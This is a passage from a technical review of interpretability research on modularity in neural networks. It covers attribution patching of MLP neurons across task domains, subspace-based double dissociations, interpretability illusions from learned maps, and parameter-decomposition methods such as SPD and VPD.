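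The larger weight changes are hard to interpret too. The researchers treat them as a measure of gradient size, but they trained with AdamW, which rescales each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so how far a weight moves depends largely on whether its gradients keep the same sign.

### Finding the neurons behind a task

Han and colleagues studied single neurons in the MLP layers of six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They chose 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different network in the human brain.

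Every task consists of minimal pairs, which are two versions of a problem that differ in one relevant detail and have different answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers kept only the pairs for which a model got both versions right.

One could find the important neurons by applying counterfactual ablation, which researchers on language models usually call activation patching, to each neuron in turn. But the smallest of the six models has 1.3 million MLP neurons, and each would need its own run for every pair. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

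score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes with the neuron's activation. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 for "keys" and 1 for "key", and each unit of activation adds 0.2 to the preference for "are". Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores zero if its activation is the same for both versions or if it doesn't affect the answer.

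The estimate assumes that the effect follows a straight line. If the neuron's influence stopped growing after the first unit, the true effect would be 0.2, half the estimate. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found a fairly weak relationship (R² = 0.27), with estimates about twice as large as the measured effects. The method can also miss important components when large positive and negative effects cancel out and leave a score near zero, as *AtP** (2024) describes.

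The approximation is probably better for the neurons that Han and colleagues scored. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to nonlinear functions in later parts of the network, and correct for it by also estimating how the gradient changes. The correction reduced the error by 72 to 90 per cent for attention heads, but by only 2 to 7 per cent for MLP neurons measured, as in Han's study, after their nonlinear function. Zhang and Wang think this is because the effects of these neurons are already close to linear.

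### Four domains in six models

For each task, Han and colleagues took the 0.1 per cent of neurons with the highest scores, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

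If each set has 2,000 neurons, these figures mean that two tasks in the same domain share about 460 neurons and two tasks in different domains share about 120. Two random sets of that size from a model with 2 million neurons would share about two. Tasks in different domains therefore share far more neurons than chance would produce, but even tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons.

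The ablation experiment tested whether the neurons found with one task also matter for another. For example, the researchers could take the top neurons for subject–verb agreement and run the model on "Katherine can't help", which should continue with "herself". During the run, they would replace those neurons' activations with the ones from "Thomas can't help". If the model then prefers "himself", the neurons carry information that both tasks use. Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

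| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain (%) | Overlap with other domains (%) | Accuracy lost within domain (points) | Accuracy lost in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9 | 1.0 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal | 20 | 14.2 | 3.1 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical | 9 | 12.7 | 4.7 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social | 9 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The results for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning form a double dissociation, which is good evidence of functional separation. For social reasoning, the difference in accuracy was in the same direction but not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The overall average also depends heavily on formal reasoning, which accounts for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. If the four domains counted equally, the average loss would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9.

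The size of the loss also depends on the type of ablation. Using activations from the alternative problem removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. Han and colleagues repeated the test on one model, Qwen2.5-32B, using mean ablation instead. The losses within a domain were 6.2 points for language, 8.0 for formal reasoning, 1.8 for physical reasoning and 1.9 for social reasoning. Losses in other domains were still smaller, so the separation remained, but the model could mostly do the tasks without information from these neurons.

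Han and colleagues also clustered the tasks by their overlap, without giving the algorithm each task's domain. The four resulting clusters matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. The pattern of overlap was similar in all six models, which is evidence of stability at the level of tasks. The comparison can't show that the same groups of neurons reappear, because neurons in different models don't correspond to each other.

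### Checking whether the prompts explain the groups

Tasks in the same domain use similar words, and this alone might make them share neurons. To test this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts. The best of four similarity measures, which uses a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, so prompt similarity can recover part of the grouping. But tasks in the same domain still shared more neurons than the similarity of their prompts would predict, whichever measure the researchers controlled for.

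These controls compare only the prompts, not the answers. Many of the formal tasks, including arithmetic and several involving code, have numeric answers, so some of the neurons they share might help the model produce numbers rather than reason formally. Scoring every neuron at the last position before the answer makes this more likely.

Another control used GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. It got both versions of a pair right 77 per cent of the time on language tasks, but at most 9 per cent in any other domain, where guessing would give 25 per cent. It usually preferred the same answer for both versions. The overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6 and was only borderline significant.

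Han and colleagues conclude that the separation appears only when a model can solve the tasks. The result shows that the datasets and the method don't automatically produce four domains. However, GPT-2 also has about 200 to 1,000 times fewer parameters than the other models and was trained differently. A closer comparison would use the same large model earlier in training, before it could solve the tasks.

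### Whether the two studies conflict

The findings are compatible, mainly because the studies examined components of very different sizes. In Han and colleagues' models, neurons for different domains were mixed in the same layers. One of them, Llama-3.1-70B, has 28,672 MLP neurons per layer, so the top 0.1 per cent for a task averages about 29 neurons per layer. So few neurons would hardly affect a score for a whole weight matrix, like the one Bhandari and colleagues used. If every layer contains a few neurons for each domain, communities of whole matrices should match the domains poorly even though the neurons are specialised.

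The tasks differ too. A typical exam question requires several skills at once, and pruning retains everything the model needs to answer it, including the ability to read the question, whereas a minimal pair isolates one detail. Han and colleagues also disrupted what a model could already do, while Bhandari and colleagues measured what it could learn. The larger models may also be more specialised. Determining how much each difference matters would require applying both methods to the same model, but the two studies could both be right.

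Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, provide some evidence that component size matters. They looked for the circuits behind ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When they treated each MLP layer as a single component, every circuit included every MLP layer, so the circuits for different skills could not be told apart by their MLP layers.

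### Beyond the top 0.1 per cent

Han and colleagues focus on a tiny fraction of each model but also report results for other cut-offs. In the table, the overlap is an average over the six models, but the accuracy losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone. The column for random sets shows the overlap expected by chance.

| Neurons per task | Overlap within domains (%) | Overlap across domains (%) | Random sets (%) | Accuracy lost within domains (points) | Accuracy lost across domains (points) |
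|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8 | 2.4 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9 | 3.0 | 0.05 | 18.3 | 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1 | 10.2 | 2.6 | 43.0 | 16.6 |

The domains remain significantly separate at every cut-off, but the separation shrinks greatly as the sets of neurons grow. At 5 per cent, tasks in different domains share almost as many neurons as tasks in the same domain. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only 2.6 points of the 10.2 per cent overlap. The extra neurons also matter to the tasks. Ablating the top 5 per cent does more than twice as much damage within a domain as ablating the top 0.1 per cent, and about eight times as much in other domains. The models therefore seem to have a small set of specialised neurons and a much larger set of useful neurons that several domains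 share.

The method also misses some shared neurons. Suppose a neuron is active during every addition problem and the model can't add without it. Its activation will be about the same for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so its score will be close to zero. Because minimal pairs reveal only neurons that respond to the detail that changes, neurons that help the model read a problem or recognise its type may serve all four domains without appearing in any of the sets. The study also leaves out attention heads, so its groups don't cover the whole model.

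### Domains chosen in advance

Han and colleagues chose the four domains before looking at the models, and selected tasks to fit them. This kept them from inventing categories to suit the results, but it also gave other divisions little chance to appear. They set the clustering algorithm to stop at four groups, so its output could not show whether three or seven would describe the tasks better. Few tasks combine domains, as a word problem about sharing a bill fairly might. Some tasks in the same domain are near-copies, such as adding two numbers and adding three, which raises the average overlap within domains.

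The link to the brain is also less direct than the study's title suggests. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of these tasks in people's brains, so assigning them to brain networks is partly a hypothesis. They argue that modularity may be a general property of intelligent systems because it has emerged separately in brains and language models. But language models learn from text that people wrote, so some of the modularity could come from the way people write about numbers, objects and feelings.

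Other researchers have tried to find groups without fixing the domains in advance. Yu, Li and colleagues propose an unsupervised method in *Discovering Decoupled Functional Modules in Large Language Models*, and *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* reports communities among features that are active together in two small models. If groups found this way matched the four domains, they would be stronger evidence for those domains, because nobody would have built the domains into the search.

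### Related results

No one seems to have directly replicated the study by Han and colleagues yet, but two related studies suggest how much the result depends on the method. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models, including four of the six that Han and colleagues used. They used a technique from brain imaging to choose the units that respond more strongly to one kind of text than to another. They compared stories about people with false beliefs to stories about outdated photographs for social reasoning, and hard sums to easy ones for mathematics.

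Setting the top 1 per cent of units to zero did not reduce accuracy on the matching tasks significantly more than doing the same to random units or the least active ones. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units reduced performance the most. The units chosen for mathematics also tended to be more important for social reasoning than the units chosen for social reasoning.

These results probably differ from Han's largely because the two teams chose their units differently. Jamaa and colleagues chose them by what they respond to, while attribution patching also considers how they affect the answer. As with the features that respond to a word without promoting it, a strong response is a poor guide to function. Jamaa and colleagues also used only ten stories of each kind, and studied the outputs of whole layers instead of MLP neurons. Hanna and colleagues warn that a few units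 in language models have extremely large activations. Comparing responses tends to select these units, and disturbing them damages the model whatever the task.

Hanna and colleagues compared tasks that depend on the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, with tasks that use language to reason or recall facts. They made each circuit just large enough to recover 85 per cent of the model's performance, rather than taking a fixed share of components. Circuits for different tasks about form had a median overlap of only 15 per cent, compared with 11 per cent between circuits for the two types of task. Judged by overlap alone, the models had no distinct group of components for the form of language.

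The results were different when they ran the circuit for one task on another, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from an altered input. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than the model does on the altered input. The median score was 0.11 between two tasks about form and 0.14 between two tasks involving reasoning or facts. Between the two types, it was only 0.01 or 0.05, depending on which type the circuit came from. These scores are low, but clustering the tasks by score separated the tasks about form from all the others, and the separation was clearer for circuits made of single neurons.

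Two circuits can therefore have few components in common even though each can partly perform the other's task. Counting shared neurons may underestimate how similar two computations are, especially if the model represents information in directions that involve many neurons.

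## Modules as directions in activation space

Two computations can use all the same neurons in a layer but occupy separate subspaces. Saha and colleagues found such modules in networks whose neurons showed no useful grouping by function. Finding them requires a method more flexible than partitioning the neurons, but a method that is flexible enough can create the separation it is meant to detect.

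### Three levels of modularity

Saha and colleagues multiply a layer's list of activations, h, by a matrix Q to get new coordinates, z = Qh. They divide these coordinates into three blocks: one for function A, one for function B, and a residual for everything else. To ablate a function, they set its block to zero and use Q⁻¹ to convert the result back into activations. They define three levels of modularity by how much freedom Q has:

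- Unit-level modularity: Q can only reorder the neurons, so each function needs its own neurons.
- Orthogonal modularity: Q can rotate the space, so each function needs its own directions, and the blocks must be perpendicular to each other.
- Linear modularity: Q can be any invertible matrix with a limited condition number, which is the most that Q stretches any direction divided by the least. The blocks no longer have to be perpendicular.

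Each level includes the previous one. In the earlier example of two neurons, one function uses a + b and the other uses a − b, and these directions lie along the two diagonals of a plot of a against b. If a = 3 and b = 1, setting a to zero changes the sum from 4 to 1 and the difference from 2 to −1. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each diagonal its own coordinate. Setting the sum's coordinate to zero then changes a to 1 and b to −1, so the sum becomes 0 and the difference stays at 2.

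If the functions read a and a + b instead, their directions are only 45 degrees apart, and no rotation can give each its own axis. A linear map can, by using a and a + b as its coordinates. Lowering a from 3 to 0 while keeping a + b at 4 separates the functions, but it also raises b from 1 to 4. This side effect grows as the two directions get closer. If the second function read a + 0.01b, the same ablation would raise b to 301, which probably never occurs in normal use. The limit on the condition number excludes such extreme maps. The condition number is about 2.6 for the map to a and a + b, and about 200 for the map to a and a + 0.01b.

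### Double dissociations without specialised neurons

The clearest results come from Saha and colleagues, who trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 11 tasks from cognitive neuroscience. Some networks used tanh and others used softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but all learned every task with over 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers compared two tasks that need different computations, responding in the direction opposite a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of neurons varied much more during one of these tasks than during the other. Only 30 per cent did in the tanh networks, which is why earlier researchers had concluded that such networks lack modules.

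At each level, the researchers trained Q so that a simple readout from block A could perform one task and a readout from block B the other. They then ablated each block at every time step and measured the network's own accuracy on new trials. They summarised the results with a double-dissociation index:

index = smaller of the two intended losses − larger of the two unintended losses

If the result is negative, the index is 0. An example comes from another set of networks, which had to judge either the motion or the colour of a stimulus, depending on a cue.

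| Ablated block | Accuracy on motion (%) | Accuracy on colour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Motion | 50.8 | 83.6 |
| Colour | 84.6 | 55.8 |
| Residual | 72.4 | 72.0 |

The intended losses average 36.4 and 31.4 points and the unintended ones 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. Guessing would be right half the time, so even a perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37 here. Indices from different tasks are therefore not directly comparable. Both judgements also depend on the residual block, so the network has shared parts as well as separate ones.

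For the two unrelated tasks, the index in tanh networks was 0.00 when the researchers chose neurons by how much they varied in each task. It rose to 0.08 when an algorithm searched for a better assignment of neurons, 0.37 after a rotation and 0.47 after a linear map. Softplus networks separated the tasks in every case, with indices from 0.59 to 0.73. These results are good evidence that tanh networks have functional separation that a partition of neurons would miss, but they aren't good evidence of predictive faithfulness.

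The motion and colour networks separated only under general linear maps, where the index averaged 0.277 across ten networks with 15 dimensions per function. Reordering or rotating gave an index near zero for every block size tried. Saha and colleagues could also predict the strength of the motion or colour signal fairly well from single directions (R² of about 0.77), but deleting these directions changed accuracy by less than 0.5 per cent, so they contributed little to the network's performance.

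### Ablation and retrieval

According to the abstract, ablation also dissociates content from style in vision models and syntax from semantics in language models. However, the experiments on these models used nearest-neighbour retrieval, and the discussion proposes ablation as a next step.

For the vision models, the researchers redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. They trained Q to bring images of the same scene close together in one block and images in the same style close together in the other. They tested Q on 100 new scenes in 100 new styles. For each image, they counted how many of its 99 nearest neighbours in each block shared its style and how many shared its content. The table shows the results for Swin-Base, an image-recognition transformer.

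| Allowed map | Style ratio | Content ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Linear | 16.1 | 5.3 |

A style ratio of 16.1 means that neighbours with the same style were 16.1 times as common in the style block as in the content block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. Most of the other vision models showed the same pattern, but style retrieval was weak in every block of the ResNets.

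The language test used sentences that shared either their meaning or their grammatical structure. A score of 0 means a block retrieved its own kind of match no better than the other block did, and 1 means only the right block succeeded. For the closest match in GPT-2 XL, the syntax score was 0 with reordering, 0.85 with rotation and 0.95 with a linear map. The semantics scores, in the same order, were 0, 0.48 and 0.79.

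These results show that a linear map can separate the information about the two properties in the models' activations. They don't show that either model uses the two separately. The directions that predicted motion and colour would also have looked promising without the deletion tests.

### Controls for the learned maps

Researchers have good reason to look for structure that is not visible in the original neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a network trained to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The intermediate steps are not visible in its weights, but a learned change of coordinates can reveal them. However, Saha and colleagues train Q with labels for the functions they hope to separate, so Q might create the separation rather than reveal it.

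Besides evaluating on new data, they ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. In Swin-Base, training with shuffled content and style labels left the retrieval ratios close to 1.

The shuffled labels are a weaker control than they seem. They contain no information about new images, so a map trained on them would fail on the test set however the model was organised. The control does show that Q hasn't merely memorised its training data.

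The related task pairs are more convincing because their labels are real. The researchers tried to separate the task of choosing the stronger stimulus from two variants, one with a delay between the stimuli and one with extra stimuli to ignore. Even with the best settings for the linear map, the index never exceeded 0.052, compared with 0.704 in softplus networks and 0.472 in tanh networks for the unrelated tasks. Similarly, a map trained on drawings of digits could not separate an image's content from which digit it showed, which is expected because the content determines the digit. Flexible maps can therefore fail when two functions overlap.

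The controls did not include an untrained network. A network with random weights can still pass on much information about an image's colours and shapes, and a trained Q might be able to sort that information into style and content. Lepori and colleagues used untrained networks to check whether their masks were creating sub-networks. The same comparison here would show how much of the retrieval result depends on what the vision and language models have learned.

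In the recurrent-network experiments, the researchers also selected maps partly by the outcome they were measuring. They kept the version of Q from training with the largest total intended loss of accuracy, rather than the last version. Testing on new trials limits the bias this could cause, and the failures on related tasks suggest that selection alone doesn't produce a dissociation.

### Misleading interventions on subspaces

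Researchers often test a direction by copying the activity along it from one input to another and checking whether the output changes as expected. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction to pass this test. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that a direction can pass by combining two others with unrelated roles. Activity along the "disconnected" direction differs between the inputs but can't affect the output, while activity along the "dormant" direction could affect the output but stays constant in normal use.

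Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that outputs its input, x. The units' activations are x, 0 and x, and the network multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so only the third unit normally contributes to the output. Suppose the network is processing x = 1, and someone replaces the component of its activations along the diagonal between the first two units with the value it has for x = 5. The activations change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Copying the third unit's activation for x = 5 would have given the same output.

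Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". They copied activity from a sentence that introduced the names in the opposite order. Copying a direction that DAS had found in one MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7 per cent. Without the part of the direction that was disconnected from the layer's output, the reduction was only 13.5 per cent. Copying the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference, by 8 per cent. A direction in the residual stream fared much better, with a reduction of 140.7 per cent before they removed its disconnected part and 127.5 per cent afterwards. (Above 100 per cent, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

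Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the test also rejects good explanations. In the three-unit network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction cuts its effect by 80 per cent, although both teams accept that this unit carries the signal. They also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak because copying the direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial shift still matters when several components contribute to an answer.

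The objection shows that a direction can have a disconnected part without being misleading, but it doesn't show that GPT-2 uses the direction DAS found in the MLP layer. Copying the whole layer did not have the same effect, so if that direction does contribute, the rest of the layer must normally cancel its contribution.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show that a map can also link two directions that a model uses for different purposes. They trained maps on Pythia-1B, a small language model, to make the gender of a sentence's subject determine whether the next verb was singular or plural, which is not a rule in English. Rotations had limited success, but a rotation followed by a linear map of just two dimensions worked well. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another can steer the output,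 even if the model never connects the two.

The same method can produce a more believable mistake. In Llama-3.1-8B, it appeared to find a variable for carrying the one in two-digit addition, where rotations had failed to find one. Changing this variable changed the answer as expected. But deleting its two dimensions only reduced accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, so the model hardly needed them for addition.

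This matters for linear modularity, which allows the same kind of map. Ablation gives some protection, since it exposed the problem in the addition task. But an ablation based on a linear map can do more than remove a function. In the example with a and a + b, removing the first function also increased b by an amount that depended on a. Such an ablation measures activity along one direction and changes it along another, so it might harm a task by disturbing directions outside the supposed module. A rotation avoids this because it measures and changes activity along the same direction. The index of 0.37 after rotation is therefore stronger evidence of separate functions in tanh networks than the 0.47 after a linear map. The motion and colour result depends entirely on linear maps, and would be more convincing if the ablated activations stayed within their normal range.

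### Maps that fit almost any algorithm

If the map is unrestricted, a successful match is almost no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly mild conditions, any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for that task by some invertible map. One condition is that different inputs always produce different activations. The map can then in effect carry out the algorithm itself, by recovering the input from the activations and producing new activations that lead to the output the algorithm requires.

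They also found nonlinear maps in practice that perfectly matched language models with random weights to an algorithm for the task with Mary and John, although the models couldn't do the task. The maps failed when the test sentences used new names, so testing on the right kind of new data can expose the problem. During training, the success of rotations followed the model's actual ability more closely, but sometimes exceeded it.

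Some restriction on the map is therefore necessary, but nobody has a principled way to choose one. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that neuroscientists have criticised linear maps as both too permissive and too restrictive. It also reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, which offers some support for starting with linear maps.

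The goal used to train a map matters too. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) examines why copying a learned direction often changes a model's output more than copying the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have three times the effect of the whole only if the rest has twice the whole's effect in the opposite direction. This happened in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, when they used DAS to find a direction that separated positive from negative film reviews. DAS usually rewards larger effects, and most of the excess disappeared when they trained it to match the effect of copying the whole input instead. Saha and colleagues' training goal did not reward large ablation effects, but their choice of which version of Q to keep did.

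### What this means for groups of neurons

A partition of neurons can reveal only unit-level modularity. In the tanh networks, a search guided by the tasks reached an index of just 0.08. A community detection algorithm with no information about the tasks would be unlikely to do better, whether the graph's edges came from weights or activity. In the softplus networks, largely separate neurons handled the two tasks, so a partition could describe those networks reasonably well.

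Community detection can suggest groups without prior knowledge of what a network does, so subspaces don't replace it. Saha and colleagues have to name two functions before they can train Q, so their method can test a proposed division but can't discover an unexpected one. It also handles only two functions at a time. Grouping directions without labels is harder than grouping neurons, because a layer has a fixed list of neurons but infinitely many directions.

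A subspace also needs a different kind of description from a group of neurons. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* that changing the coordinates inside a block preserves the meaning of interventions on the whole block, but mixing coordinates from different blocks can destroy it. If a researcher replaced the 15 coordinates of a motion subspace with 15 different mixtures of them, ablating the whole subspace would have exactly the same effect. The researcher can therefore ask what the subspace does, but the ablation results give no reason to interpret any single coordinate.

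## Splitting the weights into components that sum to the model

Parameter decomposition divides a network's weights instead of its neurons or activations. It expresses the full list of weights as the sum of several lists of the same length, called components. A weight of 0.8 might be 0.5 in one component, 0.3 in another and zero in the rest. One neuron can therefore take part in many computations, which a partition of the neurons rules out. Unlike the maps that Saha and colleagues trained, parameter decomposition doesn't require anyone to name the functions in advance.

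Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set out three aims for the components. They should sum to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. For example, if a network stores the fact that the sky is blue, a single component should hold it, even if that component spans several layers. Removing the component should affect the network's output only on inputs that use the fact.

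### Why adding up proves little

The first aim is easy to meet. Suppose a layer has two inputs, a and b, and its weight matrix W has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so its outputs are 3a + b and a + 3b. For any two-by-two matrix A, the parts A and W − A sum to W, so there are infinitely many ways to split W in two. The table shows two simple ones.

| Split | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
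| By input | Rows (3, 0) and (1, 0) | Rows (0, 1) and (0, 3) |
| By sum and difference | Rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) | Rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) |

All four components have rank one, so each reads a single quantity from the input and writes multiples of it to the outputs. These quantities are a and b in the first split, and a + b and a − b in the second. The two splits are equally simple, but the second aim can favour one of them because it depends on the data. If a and b are never both non-zero, the first split needs only one component at a time, while the second needs both. If a and b are always either equal or opposite, the second split needs only one at a time.

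Components can sum to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input, and still not explain how the network works. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Each training input gets its own component, which produces the right output for that input alone, and all the other components are declared unnecessary for it. One last component equals whatever is missing from the sum, so the set adds up to the original weights. This set uses one component per input and reproduces every output, but it is just a lookup table of the training data and can be built without knowing how the network works.

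They therefore distinguish two meanings of "faithful". A decomposition is parameter-faithful if its components sum to the original weights. It is mechanistically faithful if, for each input, removing the unnecessary components in any combination and by any amount preserves the output. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in some of the components made for other inputs ruins the output.

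The phrase "in any combination" also covers components that cancel each other out. Suppose component A raises an output by 5 and component B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all the supposedly unnecessary components together could wrongly count both as unnecessary. Removing only one shifts the output by 5, so mechanistic faithfulness requires counting both as necessary.

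### From gradients to random removal

Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), the method that Braun and colleagues introduced, trains the components in two steps:

1. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much every component affects the output.
2. Run the network with only the k most important components, and adjust them so that its output matches the original.

Two further terms push the components to sum to the original weights and penalise those that read and write in many directions.

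Researchers tested APD on toy networks whose parts they believed they knew. One network compressed five inputs, which were rarely active together, into two dimensions and then reconstructed them. Each input had its own column of weights, so the columns were the natural parts. The components pointed in almost the same directions as the columns (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but were only 89 per cent as long. Another network used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x), one for each input. Most components matched a single function, but some also performed part of a second one.

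APD was impractical for real models because each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess k, the number of components an input needs. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed both problems. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which take much less memory. Small additional networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance, g, for each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with a g of 1 stays intact, one with a g of 0.95 may lose up to 5 per cent, and one with a g of 0 may lose any amount. A penalty pushes every g towards zero, so g should stay high only where removing the subcomponent would change the output.

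On the compression networks, SPD matched the directions of the columns to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 3 per cent. On the network with 50 neurons, its result contradicted APD's. Both methods split the neurons' input weights by function, but APD also split the output weights into about 100 parts, whereas SPD treated them as one block that every function uses. The 2025 paper argues that SPD is right and that APD's result came from a poor choice of k. It also says the researchers had been unsure what the correct answer was for these weights. So even for a toy network with a single hidden layer, the researchers relied partly on the methods they were testing to determine the correct answer.

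Training can also add new computation to the components. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) warns that this can happen in unused components when a decomposition covers only a small part of a model. The paper describes decomposing GPT-2 Small using just two sentences, about the sports that Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods play. Masks carry the same danger, since they can create a working sub-network instead of finding one.

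### The five terms of the 2026 loss

Random removal tries many combinations but rarely the worst one. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random removal alone, a deliberate search could still find removals that made the model's predictions worse than random. Their 2026 method, VPD (from "adversarial parameter decomposition"), includes this search in training. It minimises

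0.5 × adversarial error + 0.5 × random error + 0.0002 × importance + 0.0001 × frequency + 10,000,000 × leftover

The terms are on very different scales, so the sizes of the coefficients don't show which terms matter most.

- Adversarial error is the change in the model's predictions after the most damaging removal that an optimiser can find. The optimiser has to respect the importance values, so it can't touch a subcomponent whose g is 1.
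- Random error is the same change after random removal. It stops training from concentrating on the worst cases and neglecting ordinary ones.
- Importance is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over positions in the text. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4, which makes the sum more like a count of the subcomponents with any importance.
- Frequency discourages a subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs. If a subcomponent is fully important at s of N positions, this term is (s/N) × log₂(1 + s). With 1,000 positions, a subcomponent important at 500 of them costs about 4.5, while two that are important at 250 each cost about 4.0 together.
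- Leftover is the average squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.

The method puts any remaining difference into an extra component for each matrix, so the components sum exactly to the original matrix by definition. The optimiser can also remove these extra components, which makes training less likely to leave useful computation in them.

### A language model in ten thousand pieces

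Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on text. They decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices but not the weights that convert tokens to activations and back. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 subcomponents available. On average, 205 of them had some importance at each position in the text.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with parts of the decomposition removed. The last column gives the share of its original training that the full model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

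| What remains | Prediction error | Equivalent training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100 |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82 |
| Subcomponents after random removal | 2.84 | 27 |
| Only subcomponents with some importance | 2.94 | 12 |

The 205 subcomponents therefore reproduce a much weaker model. The increase from 2.71 to 2.94 matters because most of a language model's training goes into improvements this small.

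For adversarial removal, the researchers measured the KL divergence from the original model's predictions, which is 0 if the predictions are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, 3.84 after 80 steps, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary the same probability would score at most 10.8. The decomposition isn't mechanistically faithful by the strict definition, because the longer searches made the model worse than uniform guessing by removing only what the decomposition had marked as removable.

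Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. A network may pack many circuits into the same neurons, and the idle ones add a little noise. Suppose 500 idle circuits each add 0.01 to an output and another 500 each subtract 0.01. Together they cancel, but an optimiser that removes only the negative ones leaves an error of 5. It would be unreasonable to call all 1,000 circuits necessary because of that error.

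This argument is reasonable but probably doesn't explain the whole failure. To stop the optimiser from exploiting noise in particular inputs, the researchers made it use the same removals for all 128 sequences in the test batch, and the predictions still collapsed. They accept that much greater robustness should be possible. They don't know how much is necessary, but suggest requiring enough to cover the removals someone would realistically make when studying or editing the model.

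### Six subcomponents or 150

Adversarial removal can change the explanation of a single prediction. In "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a small set of subcomponents behind this prediction. When the set had to work only with everything else removed, they found six subcomponents in two pathways. One carries the female gender of "princess" to the next word, and the other responds to the verb and promotes pronouns.

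These six subcomponents alone gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. But when the optimiser chose the worst combination of other subcomponents to put back, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search for a set that could withstand such combinations found 150 subcomponents, which gave "her" a probability of 0.443 in the same test. The six are enough to promote "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that favour other words.

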